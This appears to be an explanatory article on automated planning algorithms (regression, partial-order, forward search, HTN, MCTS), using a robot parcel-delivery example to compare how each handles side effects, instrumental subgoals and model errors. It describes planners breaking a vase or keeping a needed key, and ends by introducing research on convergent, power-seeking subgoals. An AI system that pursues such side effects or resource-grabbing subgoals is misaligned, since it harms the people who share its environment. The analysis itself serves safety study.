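# Planning algorithms and AI safety: how backward search, forward search, task decomposition and Monte Carlo tree search differ in risk

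## Planning problems, plans and one small example

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which programs, called planners, work out in advance which actions will lead to a goal. In *An Introduction to Least Commitment Planning*, Weld (1994) defines a planner's inputs as descriptions of the world, the goal and the possible actions. Its output is a plan, a sequence of actions that reaches the goal when a robot or other machine carries it out.

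Planners differ in their architecture, which here means the direction they search in, the objects they search over, and the guidance they use. Regression starts from the goal and works backwards to the current state. Forward search starts from the current state and simulates sequences of actions until one reaches the goal. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning breaks a given task into smaller tasks using recipes, which people usually write. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) samples possible futures and concentrates on actions whose estimated value is high or still uncertain.

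Two planners with different architectures can differ in safety even when they have the same goal and the same model of the world. A given plan does the same damage whichever planner found it, but most problems have more than one plan, and the search determines which one the planner returns. The search also determines how much of the reasoning a person can check afterwards. A problem small enough to work through by hand helps show how much the architecture can matter.

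### States, actions and goals

STRIPS, the standard format for planning problems, is named after a program that Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described in *STRIPS*. The program solved problems for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that had to navigate and push objects around. Nilsson and Fikes wanted to avoid the frame problem. An earlier system, which treated planning as pure theorem proving, needed special axioms for everything that an action leaves unchanged, such as the fact that boxes stay where they are when the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes listed only what each action changes and assumed that everything else stays the same.

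In today's version a fluent is a fact about the world that actions can make true or false. A state is the set of all fluents that are true at one moment, and any fluent outside the set counts as false. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, write a STRIPS problem as a tuple ⟨F, I, A, G⟩. F is a finite set of fluents, I the initial state, A a finite set of actions, and G the set of fluents that make up the goal. Every action a has three lists:

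- Pre(a), the preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen
- Add(a), the facts that the action makes true
- Del(a), the facts that the action makes false

An action is applicable in a state s if s contains all of Pre(a). The new state is then

δ(s, a) = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

Applying action a to state s removes the facts that a deletes, then adds the facts that a adds. If a precondition is missing from s, δ(s, a) is undefined and the action cannot take place. A plan is a finite sequence of actions, each applicable in the state the previous one produces, that ends in a state containing every fluent in G. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026), a study of how to learn action descriptions from data, still uses this remove-then-add rule.

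A goal in this format describes only part of the world. It fixes the fluents in G, but all the others can end up true or false, and this causes most of the trouble in the following example.

### The parcel example

A robot in a storeroom is holding a parcel for the lab. The lab door is locked, and the key is on a desk in the storeroom. The direct route goes through a gallery, where the robot will knock over a vase. A longer route goes through the corridor. A colleague may later want the key from the desk.

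The initial state is {at-store, key-on-desk, vase-intact} and the goal is {delivered}. Seven actions are available:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| take-key | at-store, key-on-desk | have-key | key-on-desk |
| cross-gallery | at-store, have-key | at-lab | at-store, vase-intact |
| walk-to-corridor | at-store | at-corridor | at-store |
| enter-lab | at-corridor, have-key | at-lab | at-corridor |
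| hand-over | at-lab | delivered | nothing |
| go-back | at-lab | at-store | at-lab |
| return-key | at-store, have-key | key-on-desk | have-key |

(The parcel itself has no fluent. The robot holds it from the start, and the model tracks only whether the delivery has happened.)

Only take-key and walk-to-corridor are applicable at the start. If the robot takes the key, the transition rule removes key-on-desk, adds have-key and leaves the rest alone, so the next state is {at-store, have-key, vase-intact}. Three plans that begin this way matter for what follows:

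| Plan | Actions | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| A | take-key, cross-gallery, hand-over | at-lab, have-key, delivered |
| B | take-key, walk-to-corridor, enter-lab, hand-over | at-lab, have-key, vase-intact, delivered |
| C | plan B, then go-back, return-key | at-store, key-on-desk, vase-intact, delivered |

Plan A is quick but breaks the vase, and the damage is permanent because no action adds vase-intact. Plan B takes one more step and keeps the vase intact, but it leaves the key in the robot's hand in the lab, where a colleague at the desk can't use it. Plan C makes the delivery and leaves everything else as it was in the initial state.

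All three count as full successes, and so do many other outcomes. Seven fluents allow 2⁷ = 128 different states, most of them nonsense, such as a robot in the store and the lab at once. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024) leaves such states in the formal definition, since well-written actions never lead to them from a sensible start. The robot can reach 20 of the 128 states. Ten of these contain the fluent delivered, and all ten satisfy the goal equally. The vase is in pieces in five of the ten, the key is missing from the desk in six, and only two leave both the vase and the key as the colleague would wish.

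### What a planner guarantees

A planner is sound if every sequence it returns is a plan for the problem, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Completeness can fail even in a problem this small. If the robot walks to the corridor without the key, it faces a locked door and has no applicable action, not even going back. A greedy search that follows a single path and never reconsiders could take this path and report failure, although plans A, B and C exist. Ghallab and colleagues therefore give no guarantee that such a search will find a solution.

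Soundness and completeness don't determine which plan the planner returns. In optimal planning it must return the best plan, while in satisficing planning any valid plan will do. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (2025) measures plan quality by the number of actions, while Ghallab and colleagues let each action have its own cost, with 1 as the default.

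With all costs at 1, plan A is the only shortest plan in the parcel problem, so every optimal planner, whatever its architecture, returns it and breaks the vase. If the cost of cross-gallery rises to 3, plan A costs 5 and plan B costs 4, so every optimal planner switches to the corridor. As long as every action has a positive cost, no choice of costs will produce plan C, because C consists of B and two further actions. An optimal planner will put the key back only if the goal includes key-on-desk. Even then, with all costs at 1, the robot would go through the gallery, deliver the parcel, come back and return the key in five steps, breaking the vase on the way. At these costs, C is optimal only if the goal is {delivered, key-on-desk, vase-intact}.

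So for optimal planners the quick answer from the beginning looks right, at least as far as the plan itself goes. If there is a single best plan, the goal, the actions and their costs determine it, and architecture affects only the work needed to find it. (Where several plans tie for best, architecture can still break the tie.)

Satisficing planners have much more freedom. They may return A, B or C, or a plan in which the robot picks up the key and puts it down ten times before setting off. The order in which such a planner tries options can determine whether the vase gets broken, even though nobody considered vases when designing that order.

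This freedom matters because finding an optimal plan often takes too much computation. Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete in general, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the problem's size. Each extra fluent doubles the number of possible states, so a planner for a large problem can usually examine only a small fraction of them. Some applications also don't need the best plan. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025) gives the example of the video game *Killzone 2*, where an HTN planner directed squads of enemies. Its plans were perhaps four to six actions long, and it replanned several times a second. The designers needed it to quickly produce behaviour that looked believable to players.

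### The classical assumptions

The guarantees above hold within the model, which is a drastic simplification. In *Recent Advances in AI Planning*, Weld (1999) lists the assumptions of classical planning: actions happen in indivisible steps, nothing happens except through the agent's actions, each action has only one possible effect, and the agent knows everything about its situation. Ghallab and colleagues add that the sets of states and actions are finite.

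Very few real places are like this. Ghallab and colleagues give the example of opening a door. A classical model treats this as a single action, after which the door is open. A physical robot has to identify the type of door, move close to the knob, grasp it, turn it, and pull while backing away, monitoring each step as it goes. Nau accepts that such simplifications cause prediction errors and considers these tolerable if they are infrequent and have no severe consequences. That is reasonable engineering advice, but the condition about severe consequences matters a lot for safety.

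In the parcel problem, the assumptions mean that cross-gallery always breaks the vase and enter-lab never fails. A real robot might hit the vase on only one trip in five, or find that the lock sticks. The convention that unlisted facts stay the same creates another risk. If the person who wrote the model had forgotten to list vase-intact among the facts that cross-gallery deletes, every sound planner would predict that the vase survives, and plan A would look shorter than plan B and just as harmless. Changing the search direction would not correct the model, although some planners may run into its errors more often than others.

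The colleague doesn't fit easily into a model where only the robot acts. Klassen and colleagues keep the classical assumptions but allow for other agents by dividing events into two phases. First the acting agent carries out its whole plan, and then some agent, possibly the same one, gets a turn. They compare this to roommates who share a kitchen and cook one at a time, each of whom should leave it fit for the next. The colleague comes to the desk only after the robot has finished, when the key is there if the robot followed plan C but not if it followed plan A or B.

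### Four safety properties

Planners could differ in safety in at least four respects, and the parcel problem contains a small case of each.

Understandability is how well a person can tell, from the plan and the search that produced it, what the robot will do and why each step is there. For example, a person may be able to tell that the robot takes the key because the door is locked.

Side effects are changes that a plan causes and the goal did not ask for, such as the broken vase and the missing key.

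An instrumental subgoal is a condition that a planner pursues only because it helps the planner reach another goal. Have-key is one in all three plans. Such subgoals become a safety concern when the condition is control over something that other people need.

Exploitation of errors is the tendency of a search to select plans that look good only because the model or the scoring is wrong. The gallery route would be such a plan if its description left out the vase.

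## How the four kinds of planner search

All four kinds of planner can work on the parcel problem, with the same seven actions and the same initial state, {at-store, key-on-desk, vase-intact}.

### Regression

A regression planner builds its plan from the last action to the first. It takes the current set of subgoals, picks an action that could come just before they hold, and works out what must be true before that action. For STRIPS problems, Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Progression and Regression Search*, break this into three steps: choose an action that deletes none of the subgoals, strike out the subgoals it adds, and put in its preconditions. If φ is the set of subgoals and a is the action, the new set is

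R(φ, a) = (φ \ Add(a)) ∪ Pre(a)

If a deletes any member of φ, R(φ, a) is undefined, because φ can't hold immediately after an action that makes part of it false. When R(φ, a) is defined, a state satisfies it if and only if applying a in that state produces a state that satisfies φ.

Starting from the goal {delivered}, three steps are enough:

| Subgoals | Action | New subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| delivered | hand-over | at-lab |
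| at-lab | cross-gallery | at-store, have-key |
| at-store, have-key | take-key | at-store, key-on-desk |

Both fluents in the last set are true in the initial state, so the search stops. Reading the actions from bottom to top gives plan A. *Improving Heuristics Through Relaxed Search* (2011) describes this as a search over plan tails, partial plans that reach the goal if their preconditions hold. After the second row, the tail is cross-gallery followed by hand-over, which works from any state where the robot is in the storeroom with the key.

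In the second row, the planner could have chosen enter-lab instead, which also adds at-lab. Regressing over enter-lab gives {at-corridor, have-key}. Regressing that set over walk-to-corridor gives {at-store, have-key}, the same set that regressing over cross-gallery gave in one step. A breadth-first search, which examines all shorter tails before longer ones, returns plan A. A depth-first search that tries enter-lab first returns plan B.

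Some branches of a backward search lead to physically impossible subgoals. For example, regressing {at-corridor, have-key} over take-key gives {at-corridor, at-store, key-on-desk}, which puts the robot in two places at once. *Understanding Sample Generation Strategies for Learning Heuristic Functions in Classical Planning* (2022) calls such subgoals spurious because no forward search could reach them. The regression rule doesn't filter them out, so a planner needs extra constraints to discard them early.

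Regression planners usually consider only relevant actions, those that add at least one current subgoal. Suppose the storeroom also had a lamp that the robot could switch on. No subgoal involves the lamp, so these planners would never add that action to the plan. *Duality in STRIPS planning* (Suda, 2013) explains why dropping irrelevant actions loses nothing. Regressing over an irrelevant action keeps all the old subgoals and may add new ones, so the resulting problem is at least as hard as before.

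No set in the table includes a fact about the vase either. Cross-gallery deletes vase-intact, but this doesn't conflict with any of the planner's goals. If the goal is {delivered, vase-intact}, the first step gives {at-lab, vase-intact}. Regression over cross-gallery is then undefined because the action deletes vase-intact, so the planner can only use the corridor.

Each set of subgoals stands for many states. The set {at-lab}, for example, covers 64 of the 128 combinations of fluents. Helmert and Röger give this as a reason the two search directions aren't symmetric, since forward search starts from one state while backward search starts from every state that satisfies the goal. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) counts it as an advantage because the planner doesn't have to pick one goal state to aim for.

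Suda nevertheless found an exact correspondence between the two directions. He builds the mirror image of a STRIPS problem by swapping the initial state and the goal, replacing each by its complement, and swapping every action's preconditions with its deletions. Forward search on the mirror problem then performs the same operations as regression on the original. In the parcel problem, the mirror search starts with every fluent true except delivered. The mirrored hand-over adds delivered and deletes at-lab, leaving every fluent true except at-lab, which is the subgoal that regression produced at the same point.

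Suda concludes that forward search and regression (backward search) don't differ substantially in STRIPS. The theorem supports this, but in his experiments the direction mattered a great deal for LAMA, a planner whose guidance was designed for forward search. He gave planners three minutes per problem on 1,564 competition problems and their mirror images. Running LAMA on a mirrored problem amounts to searching the original backwards. It solved 1,192 of the originals and only 175 of the mirrored versions.

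### Backward chaining and backward induction

People sometimes confuse regression with two other methods that work backwards. One is backward chaining, a way of proving statements. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR* describes a program that does this as part of its reasoning. When the program is trying to establish a conclusion, it also tries to establish the premises that would support it. For example, to prove that a robot can't enter the lab, it might try to prove that the door is locked and that the robot has no key. Proving that the door is locked doesn't change where the key is, so neither proof can invalidate the other.

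Plans that each achieve one subgoal can fail when combined, because the actions in one plan can undo the result of another. *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents* (Pollock, 1998) treats this as one of the main logical problems of planning for several subgoals. For example, a robot might have the goal {delivered, key-on-desk}. The key is already on the desk, so the best plan for that subgoal is to do nothing. Plan A achieves the delivery but leaves the key in the robot's hand, so combining the two plans doesn't achieve the whole goal.

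Backward induction solves a game by starting from the final positions, whose values are their outcomes, and working back one move at a time. Each earlier position gets the value of the best move for the player whose turn it is. This produces a value and a best move for every position. Regression produces conditions under which the last steps of a plan will work, without assigning values, and it can stop as soon as the initial state meets one of those conditions. Some methods fall between the two. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* mentions Schoppers's universal planning, which applies dynamic programming, the technique behind backward induction, to STRIPS actions.

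### Partial-order planning

Plain regression fixes the order of the actions during the search, since it places each new action before those already chosen. Partial-order planning also reasons backwards from the goal but postpones decisions about order. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) defines a partial-order plan as a set of actions with ordering constraints on some of them. The robot may carry out unordered actions in any sequence.

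The planner begins with two dummy actions, start and finish. Start adds everything in the initial state, and finish has the goal as its preconditions. The planner repeatedly picks a precondition that no action supports yet, finds an action that adds it, and records a causal link from that action to the one that needs the precondition. An action threatens a causal link if it deletes the precondition and could fall between the two linked actions.

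With the goal {delivered, vase-intact}, start supplies vase-intact to finish. The hand-over action supplies delivered and needs at-lab. If the planner chooses cross-gallery to get the robot to the lab, that action threatens the vase-intact link. The usual remedies are to order the threatening action before the supplier or after the consumer. (These are called promotion and demotion, but *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* and *DPOCL*, a description of a planner for generating discourse, use the names in opposite senses.) Neither remedy works here, because nothing can come before start or after finish. The planner has to drop cross-gallery and try enter-lab.

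Enter-lab needs have-key, which take-key supplies, and at-corridor, which walk-to-corridor supplies. Both of these actions need at-store, and their order is still undecided. But walk-to-corridor deletes at-store, so it threatens the link that supplies at-store to take-key. This time the planner can remove the threat, and it does so by ordering walk-to-corridor after take-key. The result is plan B, which has eight causal links that no action threatens.

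Causal links protect only the conditions that the plan relies on. If the goal is just {delivered}, no link protects the vase, so the planner does not treat cross-gallery as a threat.

Pollock points out that leaving the order of steps open can help the agent carry out the plan. A plan for baking bread may include turning on the oven and fetching the flour in either order. The cook can decide later which to do first, depending on which is closer.

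### Forward search

Forward search is now the dominant approach to classical planning, according to *Bilevel MCTS for Amortized O(1) Node Selection in Classical Planning* (Asai, 2025). A forward planner keeps a list of states that it has generated but not yet expanded. It selects one and expands it by applying every applicable action, then evaluates the new states and adds them to the list. Unlike a set of subgoals, each state is complete, so it assigns truth values to facts about the vase as well as the key.

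Planners of this kind differ mainly in how they choose the next state. Let g(n) be the cost of reaching state n from the start, and let h(n) be a heuristic, an estimate of the cost still to come. Dijkstra's algorithm chooses the state with the lowest g(n). The A* algorithm uses

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Greedy best-first search uses only h(n). *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) lists weighted A* as a compromise. Weighted A* multiplies h(n) by a number greater than 1, so the estimate counts for more than the cost already incurred.

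Many heuristics come from solving an easier version of the problem. *On the Discovery and Generation of Certain Heuristics* (Pearl, 1983) proposed generating them by deleting constraints. In the 8-puzzle, where a player slides numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 board, the easier version lets tiles climb over each other. Each tile can then take the shortest path to its goal position, and the total length of these paths is an estimate of how many moves the real puzzle needs. The estimate is never too high, because every solution to the real puzzle also solves the easier one. Heuristics that never overestimate are called admissible, and with an admissible heuristic A* finds an optimal solution.

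The delete relaxation applies this idea to STRIPS. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) describes FF, the most successful automatic planner at a competition in 2000. For every state its search evaluates, FF solves a version of the problem in which actions delete nothing. The robot can then be in the storeroom and the lab at once, and the key stays on the desk after the robot takes it. FF uses the length of this relaxed plan as h(n).

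Finding the shortest relaxed plan is NP-hard, so planners approximate it on large problems. An earlier planner, HSP, estimated the number of steps needed to reach each fact separately and added the estimates up. Hoffmann and Nebel give an example with two goals that share a precondition, where HSP counts the shared step twice and estimates four steps when three are enough. FF instead extracts a relaxed plan, which counts the shared step once. It finds this plan quickly, but the plan may not be the shortest, so FF's estimate isn't admissible either.

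In the parcel problem one can find the shortest relaxed plans by hand. The initial state has h = 3. A* generates these states, with all costs at 1:

| Expanded state | Action | New state | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| initial state | take-key | at-store, have-key, vase-intact | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| initial state | walk-to-corridor | at-corridor, key-on-desk, vase-intact | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| at-store, have-key, vase-intact | cross-gallery | at-lab, have-key | 2 | 1 | 3 |
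| at-store, have-key, vase-intact | walk-to-corridor | at-corridor, have-key, vase-intact | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| at-lab, have-key | hand-over | at-lab, have-key, delivered | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| at-lab, have-key | go-back | at-store, have-key | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Return-key also applies in the second state, but it leads back to the initial state, so A* discards it. The heuristic rules out the dead end in the corridor immediately, because even the relaxed problem has no solution from there. A* stops when it selects the state containing delivered, with f = 3. Every state left on the list has an f of at least 4, and h never overestimates, so any remaining route costs at least 4 and plan A is the lowest-cost plan. The state that leads to plan B is still on the list, unexpanded.

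The relaxation ignores the effects that cause the damage in this example. Suppose the goal is {delivered, key-on-desk, vase-intact}, which takes the six steps of plan C. The relaxed plan is still take-key, cross-gallery, hand-over, because without deletions the vase survives and the key never leaves the desk, so the estimate is 3. A* still finds plan C, because after cross-gallery no action can add vase-intact and the estimate becomes infinite, but the heuristic initially guides the search towards the gallery.

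Satisficing planners don't need admissible heuristics. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) uses greedy best-first search because its heuristics come from language models and may not be admissible. This search is sound and complete on finite problems, but the plan may be longer than necessary. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) also uses language models to write heuristics for forward planners, starting from code for the delete relaxation.

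FF's own search method can add extra steps to a plan. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) describes how FF looks for the nearest state with a lower estimate than the current one, adds the actions that reach it to the plan, and never removes them. Suppose the robot must deliver the parcel and finish in the corridor. The shortest plan has five steps: take-key, cross-gallery, hand-over, go-back, walk-to-corridor. FF's estimate starts at 4 and falls to 3 when the robot takes the key. Walking to the corridor lowers it to 2 because this already achieves half the goal, while crossing the gallery would leave it at 3, so FF adds the walk to the corridor to its plan. The robot then has to leave the corridor to deliver the parcel and walk back there at the end, which makes six steps.

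The longer plan happens to save the vase, but the search did not select for that. A forward search with no heuristic can do much worse. If the lamp were in the storeroom and a depth-first search tried switching it on first, the finished plan would include that step even though it doesn't help reach the goal.

### Hierarchical task networks

An HTN planner receives a task instead of a goal. *SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2011) describes one of the best-known HTN planners. Primitive tasks correspond to single actions. For every other task, called a compound task, people write one or more methods. In its simplest form, a method specifies the task it applies to, the preconditions for using it, and the subtasks that replace the task. The planner keeps replacing compound tasks until only primitive ones remain.

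For the parcel problem, suppose someone writes two methods:

| Task | Preconditions | Subtasks, in order |
|---|---|---|
| deliver-parcel | at-store, key-on-desk | take-key, go-to-lab, hand-over, go-back, return-key |
| go-to-lab | at-store, have-key | walk-to-corridor, enter-lab |

The planner starts with deliver-parcel, whose preconditions hold, and replaces it with its five subtasks. SHOP2 plans tasks in the order the robot will carry them out, so it next applies take-key to the current state. The preconditions of go-to-lab now hold, and the planner replaces this task with walk-to-corridor and enter-lab. The remaining subtasks are all primitive, and each is applicable when its turn comes, so the result is plan C.

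For the goal {delivered}, the other searches would not have returned this plan, except by taking needless steps. The HTN planner returns it because the person who wrote the first method thought of the colleague who needs the key. Nau and colleagues say that methods generally describe standard operating procedures, and such procedures often include cleaning up. Their example of trucks transporting packages has a method for returning the truck and an action that marks it as available again.

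The methods also determine which plans are impossible. Cross-gallery is still among the actions, and it is still quicker, but no method mentions it, so no plan can include it. The planner can't return plan B either, because the only method for deliver-parcel ends with return-key. Lauer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Always Told My Mom That Order Is Overrated*, state the rule formally: a solution must be executable, and the methods must be able to generate it from the initial tasks. (Some variants relax the second condition by letting the planner insert actions that no method introduced.)

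Task decomposition can express requirements that a goal about the final state can't. In a 2024 workshop paper at ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning, Goldman, Zaidins and colleagues describe a congestion zone where a driver must pay one toll for each stretch of road. The decomposition methods generate equal numbers of stretches and payments, so the planner can't produce a plan with a missing payment.

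The same restriction can rule out sensible plans. In another example from the same paper, a traveller has methods for going by rail and by air. The traveller takes a bus to the railway station and finds it closed. The traveller could take another bus to the airport, but no method contains both bus rides. The paper compares three plan-repair algorithms. One requires the whole journey to follow the methods, so it finds no repair. The other two can restart the travel task from the traveller's current location. The parcel robot's planner also reports failure if someone blocks the corridor, even though the gallery is open.

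Whether a plan achieves its goal depends on how well people write the methods. *HyperTensioN and Total-order Forward Decomposition optimizations* (2022) compares the process to following a recipe for a cake, because the plan achieves the goal implicitly, by carrying out the tasks. The formal problem may have no explicit goal, though a planner can check one afterwards if people provide it. Without such a check, a method for deliver-parcel that left out hand-over would still produce a complete plan, and the robot would return with the parcel. The team behind SHOP, the predecessor of SHOP2, made mistakes like this at the planning competition in 2000, in two of the domain descriptions they had written by hand. SHOP found incorrect solutions for some problems, and the judges disqualified it from those domains.

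The order of the methods can also matter. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) reports that planners such as SHOP2 take the first method that applies in the current state, although in theory a planner may choose any applicable method. If someone added a gallery method for go-to-lab and listed it above the corridor method, such a planner would break the vase whenever the gallery method applied.

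Methods can save a great deal of searching, but in general they don't make planning easier. Lauer and colleagues note that whether an HTN problem has a plan is undecidable, which means no program can answer the question correctly for every problem. For STRIPS, a program with enough memory and time can always answer it. HTN problems become decidable under restrictions on ordering. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) distinguishes planners that keep all tasks in a fixed order from those that leave some or all of the order open, and Lauer and colleagues show that with no ordering constraints, HTN planning is as hard as STRIPS planning.

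### Monte Carlo tree search

MCTS also moves forward from the current state, but it judges actions by simulating them many times. It works with rewards, which can express preferences between outcomes as well as a single goal. In the parcel problem, if delivery earns a reward of 1, multiplied by 0.9 for every action the robot has taken, plan A is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 and plan B is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656.

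*Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) lists four steps, which the algorithm repeats until it runs out of time:

- Selection follows promising actions down the tree of states built so far, until it reaches a state with untried successors.
- Expansion adds one of those successors to the tree.
- Simulation takes random actions from there until the episode ends or reaches a depth limit.
- Backup passes the resulting reward to every state on the path, updating their averages.

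Selection has to balance actions that have done well against actions that the search has hardly tried. The most common rule is UCT, short for Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees. In state s it picks the action a with the highest score

Q(s, a) + C √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average reward so far after taking a in s. N(s) counts the visits to s, and N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried a there. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the search tries a more often and grows slowly while it tries other actions in s. C scales the bonus. *A New Method for Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2016) uses this form of the score, while other versions put extra constants under or in front of the root.

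Consider the state in which the robot has just taken the key. It can cross the gallery, walk to the corridor or put the key back. If every simulation chooses at random among the applicable actions, the expected rewards, counted from the start of the plan, are 0.518 for the gallery, 0.466 for the corridor and 0.154 for putting the key back. They are well below the values of plans A and B because a random robot wastes time, and sometimes gets stuck in the corridor without the key. Suppose the search has visited this state ten times, the averages match these expected values, and C is 1:

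| Action | Times tried | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cross-gallery | 5 | 0.518 | 0.679 | 1.197 |
| walk-to-corridor | 3 | 0.466 | 0.876 | 1.342 |
| return-key | 2 | 0.154 | 1.073 | 1.227 |

The search tries the corridor next, even though the gallery has the best average. With more iterations, good choices gradually replace the random ones. The averages rise towards 0.729 for the gallery and 0.656 for the corridor, and the search uses most of its iterations on the gallery. It usually ends by selecting the action it has tried most often. The robot takes that action, and the search starts again from the new state.

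Given enough samples, MCTS breaks the vase, as A* does, because the designers rewarded a quick delivery and left out the vase. Unlike A*, it may choose the corridor by chance if it stops early, since its averages are noisy and sampling can miss important outcomes. Changing the reward is a more dependable way to protect the vase. A penalty of 0.1 for breaking it, discounted in the same way, lowers the value of plan A to 0.648 and makes the corridor the better choice. Plan C would remain unattractive because putting the key back earns nothing.

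Random simulation suits games such as Go better than it suits classical planning. Asai notes that a game of Go ends after a limited number of moves with a clear winner, while random actions in a planning problem may never reach the goal. MCTS planners for classical problems therefore replace the simulation with a heuristic like the ones in forward search. However, the UCT score's mathematical guarantees assume that rewards lie within a known range, and heuristic estimates have no upper limit. Asai uses a version of the score designed for unbounded values, and the resulting planner outperformed LAMA and several newer planners when the aim was to find any plan within five minutes.

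In games and many other applications, designers often replace or supplement random simulation with a neural network that estimates a state's value. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of such systems, therefore calls the third step "evaluation". The plan's quality then depends on the network's estimates as well as on the reward.

### Overlaps between the categories

Many planners combine features from more than one of the four categories. FF searches forward, but it computes its heuristic by building layers of reachable facts and then working backwards from the goal to extract a relaxed plan. Asai classifies MCTS as a kind of forward best-first search that stores its list of unexpanded states as a tree. *DPOCL* describes a partial-order planner that also breaks actions down into smaller ones, and so records both causal links and decompositions.

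HTN planners often search forward too. SHOP2 tracks the current state from the first action to the last. According to the ICAPS proceedings, the winners of all six HTN tracks at the 2023 planning competition built on PANDA, whose successful solver searches forward with heuristics. The methods still restrict which plans PANDA can return. So if an HTN planner never crosses the gallery, the methods are the reason, and a forward planner without them would lack that protection.

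| Planner | What it searches over | What guides it | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Sets of subgoals, each covering many states | Relevance to the current subgoals, often with a heuristic | Actions, initial state, goal |
| Partial-order planning | Unfinished plans | Unsupported preconditions and threats to causal links | Actions, initial state, goal |
| Forward search | Complete states | Cost so far, a heuristic, or both | Actions, initial state, goal; the planner can often derive the heuristic |
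| HTN planning | Lists or networks of tasks, often together with the current state | Methods and their preconditions, sometimes with a heuristic | Actions, initial state, tasks, methods |
| MCTS | A tree of states reached by sampled actions | Average reward plus a bonus for rarely tried actions | A model that can simulate actions, a reward, the constant C, a time limit; often a trained value function |

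## Instrumental subgoals: where each planner forms them

Plans A, B and C all begin with the robot taking the key, although the goal {delivered} doesn't mention a key. In each plan, have-key is an instrumental subgoal, because its only use is to get the robot into the lab. The four kinds of planner form this subgoal at different points, and some never record it. These differences affect whether a person can spot the subgoal in advance and whether the planner drops it once it stops being useful.

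### Final goals, subgoals and landmarks

A final goal is part of the planner's input, and the planner pursues it for no further reason. An instrumental subgoal depends on the rest of the problem as well. If the lab door were open, or the parcel had to go to the corridor instead, the robot would have no reason to take the key. This suggests a simple test: change the problem so that the condition no longer helps, and see whether the planner still pursues it. (A condition can also be both. With the goal {delivered, have-key}, the robot needs the key to get into the lab and must still have it at the end.)

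Landmarks are easy to confuse with subgoals. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) defines a landmark as a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that solves the problem, whether in the initial state, the final state or a state in between.

A landmark is therefore a feature of the problem, while a subgoal is something a particular planner pursues. At-corridor is a subgoal in plan B but not a landmark, because plan A never goes through the corridor. Vase-intact counts as a landmark because it is true at the start (i = 0), but it isn't a subgoal, since nothing in the delivery depends on it. Apart from facts true at the start, the landmarks for {delivered} are have-key, at-lab and delivered itself.

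Deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, as hard as deciding whether a plan exists, so Hoffmann and colleagues use an approximation. They work backwards from the goal, looking for preconditions that all the actions achieving a fact have in common:

| Fact | Actions that add it | Preconditions they share |
|---|---|---|
| delivered | hand-over | at-lab |
| at-lab | cross-gallery, enter-lab | have-key |
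| have-key | take-key | at-store, key-on-desk |

The last two facts are true at the start, so the process stops there. To find more candidates, it uses only the actions that could achieve a fact earliest. This restriction makes no difference here, but it can produce false candidates. In one of the paper's examples, a driver can get from A to D through E, or in one more step through B and C. E becomes a candidate landmark because the route through it is quicker.

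They then test each candidate by removing every action that adds it and ignoring all deletions. If the goal becomes unreachable, the candidate is a landmark. Without take-key the robot can't enter the lab by either route, so have-key passes. At-corridor would fail because the robot can still go through the gallery. Every candidate that passes is a real landmark, but some real landmarks fail because ignoring deletions makes the goal easier to reach.

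### Where the key appears in each planner

A regression planner adds have-key to its explicit list of subgoals when it chooses cross-gallery or enter-lab, and keeps it there until take-key supplies it. A person reading the search can see the condition and the action that introduced it. A partial-order planner keeps this information in the finished plan, as a causal link from take-key to the action that needs the key.

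Forward search keeps no such list. After take-key, the current state includes have-key alongside facts such as vase-intact, but nothing in the state marks the key as useful. The heuristic reflects the key's usefulness. In the A* search described earlier, the estimate fell from 3 to 2 when the robot took the key. Some heuristics make the subgoal more explicit by counting the landmarks that the search hasn't reached yet. In the parcel problem, three landmarks remain at the start, and two remain after the robot takes the key.

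In an HTN, the subgoal comes from the person who wrote the methods. Take-key is the first subtask of deliver-parcel, and go-to-lab lists have-key among its preconditions. The author worked out that a locked door requires a key, but the method includes the step of taking the key without the reason for it.

In MCTS, the key's usefulness shows up only in the simulations' average returns. From the initial state, simulations that take the key and then act at random earn 0.379 on average. Simulations that start by walking to the corridor earn nothing, because the robot gets stuck there without the key. The search therefore favours take-key, but the averages don't show why, and they would be the same if the useful object were a battery. If the model is a simulator without named facts, have-key may not exist as a separate item. Designers can give MCTS explicit subgoals, as in *Landmark-Assisted Monte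 Carlo Planning* (Chan, Roberts and Nau, 2025), but the paper's results, discussed below, show that this can make the search less safe.

### Landmarks and convergent subgoals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls an action instrumental to an objective when it helps achieve that objective, and convergently instrumental when it helps achieve a range of objectives. Similarly, a convergent subgoal is a condition that helps achieve a range of goals.

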